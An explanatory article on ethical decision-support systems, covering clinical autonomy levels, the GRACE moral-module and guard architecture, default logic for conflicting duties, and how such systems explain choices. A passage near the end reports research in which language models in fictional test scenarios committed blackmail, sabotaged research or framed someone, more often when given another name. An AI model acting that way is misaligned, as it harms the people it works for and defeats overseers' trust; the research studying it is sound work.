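# Ethical decision-support systems that explain their choices and learn from experience

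## What an ethical decision-support system is

An ethical decision-support system is software that assesses options on moral grounds and then either advises the person making the choice or limits what another system may do. Researchers have proposed such systems for settings including hospitals and armed forces. The work belongs to machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence research. The field's name dates from 1987, but it gained academic momentum only from 2004, according to the thesis chapter *Background knowledge and State of the Art*. Researchers in the field usually aim to build what the philosopher James Moor called an explicit ethical agent, a program that identifies and processes ethical information about a situation. A pill dispenser that locks after the maximum daily dose also protects its user, but only because its designer anticipated overdoses; the dispenser itself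 has no representation of harm or duty.

A sixty-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot refuses an amputation. Her surgeon expects her to live if she has it and die if she doesn't. *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* explains that in the United States, a competent patient may refuse most medical treatment, even for frivolous reasons. Someone must first have told her about the alternatives, the likely side effects, the chance of success and what will probably happen if she declines. These rules leave open whether she understands her situation, whether fever has clouded her judgment, and how hard her surgeon should try to change her mind tonight.

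Software could help there by listing facts that nobody has checked or showing how ethicists judged similar refusals in the past. It could recommend a capacity assessment (a structured test of whether a patient can understand and reason about a decision) before anyone accepts the refusal, and explain why. If connected to the hospital's ordering system, it could also hold back an order for surgery without consent.

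### The working parts

An ethical decision-support system starts with the morally relevant facts, the features of a situation that count for or against an action. Human ethicists already use checklists to find these. The Center for Medical Ethics and Health Policy's *2026 ethics work up*, a guide from Baylor College of Medicine, directs ethicists to consider not only the patient but also relatives who may have to take on long-term care, other patients whose treatment a decision may delay, staff, the hospital's finances and society. It lists rights separately, defining them as justified claims that others act or refrain from acting. For the woman with the gangrenous foot, the facts might include a son who would have to nurse her, her temperature, and a sedative she took an hour before she refused. A program that reads her record will find the sedative only if a nurse charted it, and the later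 parts of the system cannot weigh a fact that never reached the software.

Several designs weigh duties using the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. For example, a doctor's duty to keep a confidence gives way when silence would expose the patient's partner to serious harm. Two decades ago, Anderson and colleagues described in *MedEthEx* a prototype adviser for health workers that learned from cases how to settle conflicts between such duties. Both this prototype and a later one, *METHAD*, use duties from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

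Clinical duties have no fixed order of priority, according to *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*. Sometimes the patient's autonomy prevails, and sometimes it yields because her capacity is diminished or because serious and irreversible harm is so likely. This counts against designs that rank principles strictly. *Background knowledge and State of the Art* describes one such design, Ethicaa, a system for groups of software agents. Each agent discards the actions that its top principle rules out, then applies the next principle to those left, until one action remains. Such a program accepts a delirious patient's refusal if autonomy ranks first, and overrides a lucid patient's refusal if preventing harm does.

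Default rules can avoid this problem. A default rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. For example, "accept a patient's refusal" is a default rule, and when a patient cannot understand what refusing means, the stronger rule "protect a patient who cannot understand what refusing means" defeats it. This ranks two conditional rules, so nobody has to decide whether autonomy outranks welfare in general. A reason theory is a set of such rules, which link morally relevant facts to obligations, together with an order for resolving conflicts between them. The moral module is the part of the program that uses the reason theory to work out which kinds of action are permissible. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) builds an architecture around a moral module.

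Other designs use numbers. GenEth, a tool for ethicists described in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018), gives each action a row of whole numbers showing how far it satisfies or violates each duty. Accepting the woman's refusal might score +2 on respect for autonomy and −2 on preventing harm, while going back in the morning to argue with her might score −1 and +1. The scores alone don't determine which action is better, so ethicists make that judgment, and GenEth infers a general principle from their answers to such comparisons.

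The moral module works with kinds of action, such as "find out whether she understands", while a hospital computer works with particular orders. The guard checks each order against the permitted kinds and lets it through or blocks it. Classifying an order can be hard. For example, sending a psychiatrist to her bedside at midnight could count as finding out whether she understands or as pressure.

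The system also has to explain its choices. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the choice. If the guard blocks the surgical order because the consent field is empty, but the screen shows a paragraph about human dignity, the explanation is unfaithful, though the paragraph may be good ethics. A choice can also be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, point out that current methods, such as maps of the image regions that most influenced a classification, show how a model reached a decision but typically do not justify it.

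The system can learn from what happened if a moral advisor judges it afterwards. The advisor may be one user, an expert committee or even another program. Jahn and colleagues want the advisor to give case-based feedback: a verdict on one concrete action, the reason for the verdict, and what should have happened instead. For example, the advisor might judge that accepting the refusal last night was impermissible because the patient was feverish and confused, and that the staff should have assessed her capacity first.

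The surgeon has to decide whether to follow the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means that she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Good advice does not guarantee this, because people tend to over-trust computers. Seeamber and Badea report the worry that explanations could make people worse at spotting errors.

### Advice and delegated action

How much the surgeon really decides depends on how the hospital builds the software into its work. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint that the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) published in November 2026, propose a five-level "clinical autonomy gradient". Applied to the woman's refusal, by way of illustration, the levels might look like this:

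| Level | Name | What the software might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the surgeon the legal test of competence |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a capacity assessment and gives the reason |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the request for the assessment and sends it once the surgeon approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the request unprompted, under a standing rule for refusals of life-saving treatment |
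| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the follow-up for several days and changes the plan as her condition changes |

The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2 the software begins to prepare actions that it can carry out, so a person must give explicit, informed authorization in each case before it does so. At A3 it can act without this authorization for each case. Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same program can be at A1 for amputations and at A3 for appointment reminders. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter et al., 2025) proposes a system split in this way, which would act alone on some patients' cases and support the clinician on others, according to set criteria.

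A guard is hard to place in the scheme. It never starts a treatment, but it can block one without anyone approving the block for that patient, so it seems to be A3 by Liu and Liu's criterion. The same would be true of the ethical governor, a proposed software check that can veto a military robot's use of force.

Utah plans to move one task from A2 to A3. In October 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from August AI authorizes refills of existing prescriptions for stable adults but cannot start a drug or change a dose. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), licensed prescribers will at first review refills before they reach the patient, and in later phases will review them afterwards.

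The state office behind the pilots posted draft legislation on 24 November that would write a similar distinction into law. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a clinician's affirmative decision, a "directive" one acts before review under an approved protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" one diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. To be meaningful, a review must involve a licensed clinician looking at the system's output for that individual patient before the patient receives it. A surgeon who approved forty recommendations in one batch would probably not meet that standard.

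Refills are a poor guide to moral decisions, because a pharmacist can check a refill against the record, but no record shows whether it was right to keep arguing with a frightened woman. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sets out a class of tasks that physicians should not delegate, marked by high-stakes judgment, weak verifiability, time-critical consequences or potentially irreversible harm. Her case has all four features. The American Medical Association's non-binding framework of October 2026 rests on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. It is much less clear what would count as evidence for a moral recommendation than for a refill. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain the appropriate level. For choices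 like hers, A1 is probably the highest level a hospital could now defend.

### Written rules, learned behaviour and hybrids

Designers can build ethics into a machine by writing rules in advance, by letting the machine learn from data, or by combining the two. Researchers call these approaches top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

People can read written rules, and engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical check of a program against a specification, to show that a program stays within them. But two rules can conflict in ways nobody foresaw. *Background knowledge and State of the Art* gives the example of a drone that can stop only one of two missiles, when one is heading for a hospital and the other for the arsenal that protects the country. A rule to save lives and a rule to preserve the defences are usually compatible, but in this case somebody must already have ranked them. People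 also disagree about what the rules should be. In MIT's Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable accidents, Western participants favoured saving the young over the old more than Eastern participants did. Seeamber and Badea take such differences as a reason to doubt that written rules are enough on their own. Fixed rules also become outdated as people's norms change, and of ten approaches in a survey that the thesis chapter cites, only one could keep adapting to such changes.

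A learning system acquires a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. A policy could include the rule "If a competent patient refuses, record the refusal and offer a second conversation." If a policy π assigns action *a* to situation *s*, then π(*s*) = *a*. A probabilistic policy instead gives each action a probability π(*s*, *a*), and the probabilities for any one situation add up to 1.

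The system can learn its policy from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it instead acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more. Two of the papers that Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) review in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* use a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts counts as wrong. A designer could express that by taking away points for each ghost eaten. In a hospital simulation, a program might start by sometimes telephoning the family before asking the patient and sometimes asking the patient first. If it loses a point whenever it calls the family first and gains one whenever it asks the patient first, then after enough trials it would always ask the patient first, without having been told why.

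A system that learns can handle situations that no rule-writer thought of, but it is harder to understand. An inspector may have to study its training data, which can run to millions of items, to find out what it will do. Jahn and colleagues note that Delphi, a program trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, predicted such judgments accurately but still showed systematic biases.

Some researchers call the choice between being interpretable and being adaptable a false dichotomy, and some older systems support this view. GenEth is bottom-up in the usual classification because it learns from ethicists' decisions, but it learns a logical formula that a person may be able to read if it stays short. Whether people can interpret a learning system therefore depends largely on how it stores what it has learned. Hybrids keep explicit rules or cases and revise them with experience, but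 this does not guarantee that a system will suit every use. One early hybrid in the thesis chapter looks up the most similar past case before acting and drops any action that was unethical in that case. If it finds no case close enough, it acts first and evaluates the consequences afterwards, which might be acceptable for managing household electricity but not for surgery.

An ethical decision-support system may not always be able to give its real reasons. A moral module can display the rule it applied, but a hybrid system may use a neural network to read the patient's notes and choose which facts the module receives. The reason for the outcome can then lie in the network's processing, which no rule describes.

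An ethical decision-support system that learns from experience can learn the wrong thing. The chatbot Tay picked up racist remarks from Twitter trolls, which was easy to see, but other failures will be harder to notice. One reinforcement learning method rewards an agent for behaving like the people in a dataset, on the assumption that most of what people do is ethical. If a hospital's staff had for years given up sooner on persuading poor patients than rich ones, a program that learned from their decisions would do the same, and might present this bias as a rule about respecting refusals.

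## How moral reasons are turned into permitted actions

An AI agent that runs on a single learned policy uses the same calculation to pursue its goal and to stay within moral limits. Jahn and colleagues consider this a design error. In January 2026 they proposed an alternative, GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), which surrounds an existing agent with a moral module and a guard. Their running example is TherapAI, an imaginary chatbot that supports people with mental health problems, though they state that they do not endorse hasty use of AI in psychotherapy.

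### The flattening argument

Two equations describe an ordinary agent:

bₜ = u(bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = π(bₜ)

At each step *t*, the agent updates its internal state *b* using a new observation *o*, and its policy π then selects an action *a*. For a chatbot, the observation might be the patient's latest message, and the state would hold the conversation so far. The policy alone must determine how to help the patient recover, what confidentiality requires, and which takes priority when they conflict. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem.

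Suppose the chatbot alerts nobody after a patient mentions self-harm. It may have misjudged the danger, given confidentiality too much weight, or learned in training to stay silent because patients it reported tended to quit. An investigator who can examine only the policy π, often a large neural network, has no good way to tell which. Jahn and colleagues call this fault opacity and list three more. Such a policy is brittle, because norms that are only implicit in a network tend to fail in situations unlike those in its training. The patient's psychiatrist has no stated rule to contest. Anyone who wants to verify that the chatbot keeps confidences must test the entire policy, because no separate part is responsible for confidentiality.

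They also offer a philosophical argument. An agent faces several kinds of "ought", including prudential, legal and moral ones, and they doubt that a single decision procedure can straightforwardly combine them. This is controversial. Spencer Case, whom they cite, has argued that any pluralism worthy of the name is false. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the philosophical one, because separate parts are easier to test even if every "ought" reduces to one. But the paper does not measure any of the four faults. Opacity and the lack of anything to contest follow fairly directly from how neural networks store what they have learned. Brittleness is an empirical claim, and a well-trained single policy might not be brittle.

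### Three modules in place of one policy

GRACE replaces π with three functions. Leaving out the internal state that each one keeps, they are:

Φ = MM(oₜ)

p = DMM(Φ, oₜ)

aₜ = Guard(p, Φ, oₜ)

The moral module (MM) takes the observation and returns Φ, the set of permissible kinds of action. The decision-making module (DMM), which contains the original agent, proposes the action *p* that it estimates will best serve its goal while fitting Φ. The guard then returns either *p* or nothing. If it returns nothing, the DMM must choose again.

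In GRACE, a primitive action is something the agent can execute directly, like dialling a number. A course of action is a series of primitive actions together with the states of the world they lead to. A kind of action, such as "assess self-harm risk", is a logical formula that is true of some courses of action and false of others. Moral reasons apply to kinds of action. For example, a therapist can have a reason to respect a patient's privacy, but hardly a reason to produce one particular string of characters. Jahn and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a single movement is at once moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder.

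Because the two modules are separate, only the moral module has to reason with explicit symbols, so that people can read and correct its rules. The decision module can be any neural network. The moral module can also send its reasons along with Φ, so the decision module does not have to learn by trial and error why certain actions keep failing.

The guard resembles a shield, which in reinforcement learning is a program that blocks actions that might violate a safety constraint. Engineers can sometimes generate a shield automatically from a logical statement of the constraint, and Jahn and colleagues suggest building some guards this way from moral constraints. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, had already designed a moral shield for a simulated delivery robot. For each duty, their program lists the primitive actions that could begin to fulfil it. The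 shield allows only actions listed for every duty in force.

GRACE's guard applies a looser test, accepting any action that falls under *some* permissible kind. Read literally, this test permits too much. Suppose a patient gives the chatbot his address and asks it not to discuss his family. Φ then contains "protect the address" and "follow the wish". A reply that avoids his family but forwards his address to an advertiser fits the second kind, so the guard accepts it. Requiring an action to fit every kind in Φ would prevent this, but the agent would be unable to act whenever two kinds exclude each other. A working version would have to give the guard groups of compatible duties and require an action to satisfy every duty in at least one group. Baum and colleagues' program does roughly this by picking one consistent set of duties and enforcing all of it.

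### Horty's default logic

The moral module needs a logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. According to *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), classical logic suits norms in that people either observe or violate them, but a new norm can also override an older one.

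Reiter introduced default rules in 1980 to handle exceptions. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) describes each rule as having a prerequisite, one or more justifications, and a consequent. If the prerequisite is true and the justifications are consistent with all the information the program currently has, the program concludes the consequent. For example, if a patient expresses a wish and nothing known rules out following it, the program concludes that the wish should be followed.

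The order in which a program applies such rules can change the result. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't. Whichever rule the program applies first blocks the other, so it can derive either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't. Logicians call each possible set of conclusions an extension.

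The philosopher John Horty writes a reason theory as ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W is a set of facts, D is a set of default rules, and δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ takes priority over rule δ. The ordering is partial, so some pairs of rules may have no ranking.

Baum and colleagues set out how a program derives obligations from such a theory. Any selection of rules from D is a scenario, and the program tests every rule against each scenario:

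- The scenario *triggers* a rule if the facts, together with the conclusions of the scenario's own rules, imply the rule's premise.
- The scenario *conflicts* with a rule if the same facts and conclusions imply that the rule's conclusion is false.
- A triggered rule *defeats* a lower-priority rule if its conclusion, given the facts, contradicts the lower-priority rule's conclusion.

A rule is binding in a scenario if the scenario triggers it, the scenario does not conflict with it, and no other rule defeats it. A scenario is proper if it consists of exactly the rules that are binding in it. Proper scenarios are the ones an ideal reasoner would choose. Often there is only one, and its conclusions are the agent's obligations. When there are several, Baum and colleagues adopt what Horty calls the disjunctive account, on which the agent may choose any one of them and must fulfil all the obligations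 in it.

### The therapy assistant

TherapAI starts with two rules: protect sensitive information (the privacy rule) and do what a patient explicitly asks (the wish rule). The wish rule has priority.

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location counts as sensitive and he has made no request, so only the privacy rule applies, and Φ contains only "protect the location". An emergency call would disclose his location, so the decision module proposes doing nothing. The guard approves because doing nothing keeps the location private.

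A human overseer's correction then gives the system a harm rule, which requires it to report the risk if harm is foreseeable. This rule has priority over the privacy rule but is not ranked against the wish rule, because the patient in the corrected case had not expressed a wish.

Next the patient sends the same message and adds a plea not to intervene. His words now trigger all three rules. The program must also take into account that reporting the risk would reveal his location and go against his wish. Three rules allow eight scenarios, and the definitions above give these results:

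| Rules in the scenario | Rules binding in it | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wish, harm | No |
| Privacy | Wish | No |
| Wish | Wish | Yes |
| Harm | Harm | Yes |
| Privacy, wish | Wish | No |
| Privacy, harm | None | No |
| Wish, harm | None | No |
| Privacy, wish, harm | None | No |

There are two proper scenarios, one containing the wish rule and the other the harm rule. This agrees with Jahn and colleagues, who find that TherapAI may either report the danger or respect the patient's wish. The rules give it no reason to prefer either action.

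The decision module therefore makes the choice. In the worked example, it chooses to call for help because this best fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy. A chatbot whose developer had trained it to keep patients in conversation might choose differently, and its guard would allow that under the same rules. The overseer criticized the chatbot for doing nothing the first time, but a patient can make inaction permissible again by adding a short plea not to intervene.

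Jahn and colleagues present the decision module's freedom as useful. A neural network can estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would succeed, and a good therapist would want to know both. But how likely the harm must be before it justifies breaking a confidence is a moral question. If the network sets that threshold, the decision is again opaque, with no rule to contest, in the case where a life is at stake. Baum and colleagues' earlier design settled ties by choosing a proper scenario at random. That would be a dreadful way to decide how to treat a suicidal patient, but an inspector would know how the program had made the choice.

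Adding the missing priority would remove this tie, but if the harm rule always beat the wish rule, the system would have to report a competent patient who declined a life-saving operation and asked it to tell nobody. Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains a version of Horty's framework in which reasons themselves set the priorities among rules, so the priorities depend on context. The harm rule might then beat the wish rule only when the danger is imminent or the patient lacks capacity. This is closer to how clinicians reason, but someone must write those conditions, and the software must be able to detect when they hold.

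A fixed ranking of rules cannot resolve some ties. GRACE ranks general rules but not different applications of the same rule. If the patient begs the chatbot not to intervene and a minute later begs it for help, he triggers the wish rule twice, with incompatible results. People in a crisis are often ambivalent, so this could be common.

A subtler problem is that the harm rule defeats the privacy rule in both proper scenarios, including the one in which the system doesn't report the harm. Φ therefore contains nothing that protects the patient's location, even if the decision module chooses to leave him alone. A more careful definition might restore a defeated rule whenever the system doesn't act on the rule that defeated it.

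Deadlocks are not a defect in the logic itself. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* argues that rival conclusions should be kept open because a more sceptical reasoner would discard viable obligations too early. The moral module can detect a deadlock because it finds more than one proper scenario, and a designer could have it refer every such case to a person. This is easy for software that only advises a clinician, since it can display the options with a note that its rules do not rank them. A chatbot that talks to patients at night needs someone on call to take these cases.

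### Recognizing facts and classifying actions

The logic can be applied only once the system holds facts such as "harm is foreseeable". In the worked example, the moral module infers the relevant facts from the patient's message, but Jahn and colleagues do not specify how. Baum and colleagues assume that every situation comes with correct labels. That is reasonable for a simulation, where the programmer knows who is drowning, but patients seldom state their plans clearly, and one might write only that he is going to the park and is grateful for everything.

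Suppose the moral module misses the danger in a message like that but detects a request to be left alone. Φ then contains "protect the location" and "follow the wish". If the language model in the decision module recognizes a farewell and proposes an emergency call, the guard blocks the call because it is neither kind of action. The single policy that Jahn and colleagues criticize could have made the call. They say that the agent might in principle challenge how the moral module applies its rules, but the moral advisor would make the final decision. In an emergency, this would help only if the advisor answered quickly.

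The opposite mistake is also dangerous. If the module classifies "this job is killing me" as a sign of foreseeable harm, reporting may become the only permissible kind of action. The permitted actions therefore depend heavily on where somebody sets the threshold for "foreseeable", which the ordering of the rules doesn't specify.

Designers can put some of this recognition into rules that people can read. *MAC* (2026) describes language models that learned written rules for marking private information in legal, healthcare and financial texts. They learned nine rules on average, which a hospital could inspect and edit. The rules typically defined what to mark, sometimes with examples and exceptions. Small models often produced repetitive or poor rules, and larger ones did much better. A recognizer like this might suit TherapAI's privacy rule. Foreseeable harm is probably much harder to define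 in so few rules, because the same words can be a joke from one patient and a warning from another.

A similar difficulty arises when the guard classifies a concrete action. In the worked example, the decision module proposes dialling a number, and the guard might reject the call if the number isn't an emergency number. This check is sensible but doesn't ensure that the risk is reported, because the caller also has to explain who is in danger and where. If the chatbot gets through but describes the wrong park, it hasn't reported anything useful. A message to the patient's sister or to a clinic's unattended inbox might also count as a report, depending on who reads it and when.

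The guard must decide whether a primitive action *a* in situation *s* accords with a kind of action φ, written *a* ⊨ₛ φ. Jahn and colleagues concede that this is not trivial when outcomes are uncertain and may raise hard philosophical questions about action. They recommend temporal logics, which can express requirements such as "disclose the location only after reaching the emergency service", and accept that some checks will be probabilistic at best. Baum and colleagues avoided the problem by telling their program in advance which actions could begin each kind of action in every situation. They describe learning this link as a challenge for future work.

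*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* surveyed benchmarks for AI agents in other fields and found that 85 per cent had no concrete policies, relying instead on vague goals or common sense. Where benchmarks did specify policies, symbolic checks could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements, often with little overhead and without making the agents less useful. This suggests that symbolic checks could enforce rules like "never send a record outside the hospital". Moral duties such as reporting a foreseeable risk are more likely to be among the requirements that the checks could not enforce, or among the goals that were never made concrete.

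Nobody yet knows how often GRACE would fail in these ways. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with scenarios and leave evaluation to later work. They report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are building a full open-source version. They plan to measure how much moral guidance slows an agent down or makes it less effective, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, and whether it can take advice from real human overseers.

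### A single model trained on written principles

Some AI developers think that a single model can learn to handle moral conflicts well enough without a separate module. Anthropic publishes a long document of principles, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and uses it to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* explains that the company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules often don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly when they don't can defeat their purpose, while judgment can adapt and weigh competing considerations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

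The therapy example gives this view a good deal of support. Suppose the patient adds that his sister is with him and has taken away his pills. An experienced therapist would immediately take this into account, and a language model may well do so too, because its training data includes many accounts of people in similar situations. GRACE's three rules don't cover it. Its logic also doesn't account for degree. Once the harm rule applies, it defeats the privacy rule whether the patient risks a bruise or death, and however damaging the disclosure would be. Under the definitions above, several weaker reasons also can't combine to outweigh a stronger one, though a person would often let them add up.

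Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model on narrow rules can distort its character. A model trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does not benefit the person, might generalize into one that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. GRACE largely avoids this danger because its rules stay outside the network, unless developers train the network on the guard's rejections.

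Training on written principles usually has several stages. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers first train a model on synthetic documents that discuss the principles in various settings. They then collect good answers to questions where a principle applies. The model that writes these answers is shown the principles, but the researchers remove them before training on the answers, so that the trained model learns to answer without being shown them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a second model judges consistent with the principles.

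The best evidence that such training carries over to new situations comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 per cent of runs. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

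Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead of about 85 million. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant principles more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

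These results weaken the charge of brittleness, because the model learned from giving advice in conversation and then behaved better in a considerably different setting, where it had to act for itself. They are less informative about dilemmas like TherapAI's. Blackmail is plainly wrong, so the tests measured whether a model would avoid obvious wrongdoing, not how it balances a patient's wish against his safety. The researchers also work for the company that makes the model. They acknowledge that their scenarios cover a limited range of failures and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

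One of their findings is a reason not to rely on the model alone. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A company that builds a therapy chatbot on someone else's model will usually rename it. If a new name can weaken the effect of a model's moral training, the chatbot may be less reliable than the original model, though Kutasov and colleagues' later methods may have reduced this problem.

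Written principles don't fully determine what a model learns either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same final training. The models could end up with different values, so written principles can steer a model, but an inspector who examined only the final training data could not predict the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained on one general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, behaved quite well, though more specific principles gave developers better control. The model fills in a vague principle from its earlier training data, and any bias this introduces can be hard to detect before release. A psychiatrist who disagrees with TherapAI's harm rule can point to the rule and ask for a change, but she has no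 comparable rule to point to if a single model has absorbed a poor notion of "harm" from the internet.

Researchers are also trying to give single models readable rules. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that the principles it reports match how it responds to requests. The training used 756 examples from eight categories of request, and agreement also improved in two categories that the researchers had left out of training. A psychiatrist could then read and dispute the reported principles. But a report that usually matches the model's behaviour doesn't control that behaviour, whereas changing a rule in GRACE's moral module changes what the guard will allow.

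Askell and colleagues accept that judgment is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than rules, which covers much of what Jahn and colleagues criticize. Askell and colleagues also say rules are preferable when errors would be very serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. The case of a patient who threatens to hurt himself meets the first condition and arguably the second.

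Designers could therefore combine the two approaches, since GRACE can contain almost any agent, including a model trained on written principles. Whether the rules should be able to overrule the model remains in dispute. A guard would stop some of the wrongs that a well-trained model still commits, but it would also stop the model from rescuing a patient whose danger the moral module had missed. Under a firm default in Anthropic's document, Claude should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. That is more definite than anything TherapAI's rules provide once the patient has asked it not to intervene. But the default leaves open whether to break the patient's confidence by calling emergency services on his behalf.

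## How the system explains a choice, and how to tell whether the explanation is true

Suppose a depressed patient writes to TherapAI, which already has its harm rule, that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. He does not ask it to stay out of his plans. The chatbot calls the emergency services and gives them his location, and his psychiatrist later asks why it broke confidentiality. A program can answer her in four ways, and the three rules in the therapy example are simple enough that a reader can work out most of the answers by hand.

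### Traces, contrasts, counterfactuals and arguments

A trace lists the rules that a program applied and the facts that triggered them. For the emergency call it would run:

1. The moral module labels two facts. The message contains the patient's location, which is sensitive, and harm to him is foreseeable.
2. The location triggers the privacy rule, and the foreseeable harm triggers the harm rule. The wish rule doesn't apply, because he has asked for nothing.
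3. The two triggered rules conflict, because reporting the risk discloses the location.
4. The harm rule has priority and defeats the privacy rule. The only permissible kind of action is "report the risk".
5. The decision module proposes calling the emergency number, and the guard lets the call through.

Recording a trace takes little computation, because the program only has to save each step. Langley recounts in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019) that early explanation systems recorded their chains of inference and repeated them on request. Langley adds that a program must also be able to find the relevant part of the record later, and should share only what the question requires. A hospital system might apply hundreds of rules to one patient, more than a psychiatrist would read.

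She probably wants to know why the chatbot called rather than keeping the location private. A contrastive answer gives only the reasons that separate the choice from an alternative the questioner names. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) describes a method that finds the reasons shared by the case for accepting the choice and the case for rejecting the alternative. Here the shared reasons are the foreseeable harm and the harm rule, so the answer is "because harm was foreseeable, and the harm rule outranks the privacy rule".

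If she asks why the chatbot called rather than avoiding the subject of his family, the overlap is empty, because those two actions never conflicted. An empty result can be useful because it shows her there was no conflict to explain. In other cases, *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) points out, the explanations for two outcomes may have no features in common. Then there is no single best contrast, and somebody has to choose a criterion for picking one, which affects what the psychiatrist sees.

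A counterfactual answer tells her what would have changed the choice. To find it, the program alters one thing and runs the rules again:

| Change to the case | Kinds of action then permitted | What happens to the call |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is not foreseeable | Protect the location | The guard blocks it |
| The location is not sensitive | Report the risk | No change |
| The patient asks the chatbot not to intervene | Report the risk, or follow the wish | It becomes optional |
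| The privacy rule outranks the harm rule | Protect the location | The guard blocks it |

Every row changes a fact except the last, which changes a rule. The psychiatrist may find the third row the most useful, because it exposes a weakness in the rules that neither the trace nor the contrast shows. Testing one change at a time takes little computation, but some changes matter only in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

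The remaining kind of answer gives an argument and the objections it defeated. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) builds this answer from the norms and principles behind the argument for the decision, those behind an argument that defends it, and the priorities among the principles. In plain English, the chatbot might tell the psychiatrist, "The risk had to be reported because harm was foreseeable. The call disclosed the patient's location, which is normally protected, but preventing harm takes priority."

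She might also ask how easily the argument could be overturned. In *Stable Normative Explanations*, Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023) call an explanation stable if it still explains the decision whatever further facts come to light. In their example, the law forbids credit business without a licence, a licence normally permits it, and insolvency leads to a ban that outranks the licence. If a person may not lend because they are insolvent and therefore banned, the explanation is stable, since no other rule in the example overrides the ban. The explanation that a person may lend because they have a licence is unstable, since it would fail if they turned out to be insolvent.

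The explanation of the emergency call is unstable too, because a plea not to intervene would remove the obligation to report. A clinician would want to know that before relying on the explanation. But Di Florio and colleagues show that checking stability is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules. Thirty undecided yes-or-no facts already give more than a billion possible combinations.

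### Explaining and justifying

An explanation can correctly identify what caused a choice without justifying it, which requires showing why the choice was right. Before the overseer corrected it, TherapAI did nothing when it received the same message. It could have truthfully cited the privacy rule as its reason, but the patient might still have died.

The reverse can happen with a language model. It might recommend the call because the word "park" often came up in emergency transcripts in its training data, then write two good paragraphs about the duty to protect life. Those paragraphs justify the call but have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it. The psychiatrist can use them to judge last night's decision, but not to predict what the model will recommend for tonight's patient. Because he writes from his kitchen, the model might recommend leaving him alone and write two equally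 good paragraphs about confidentiality.

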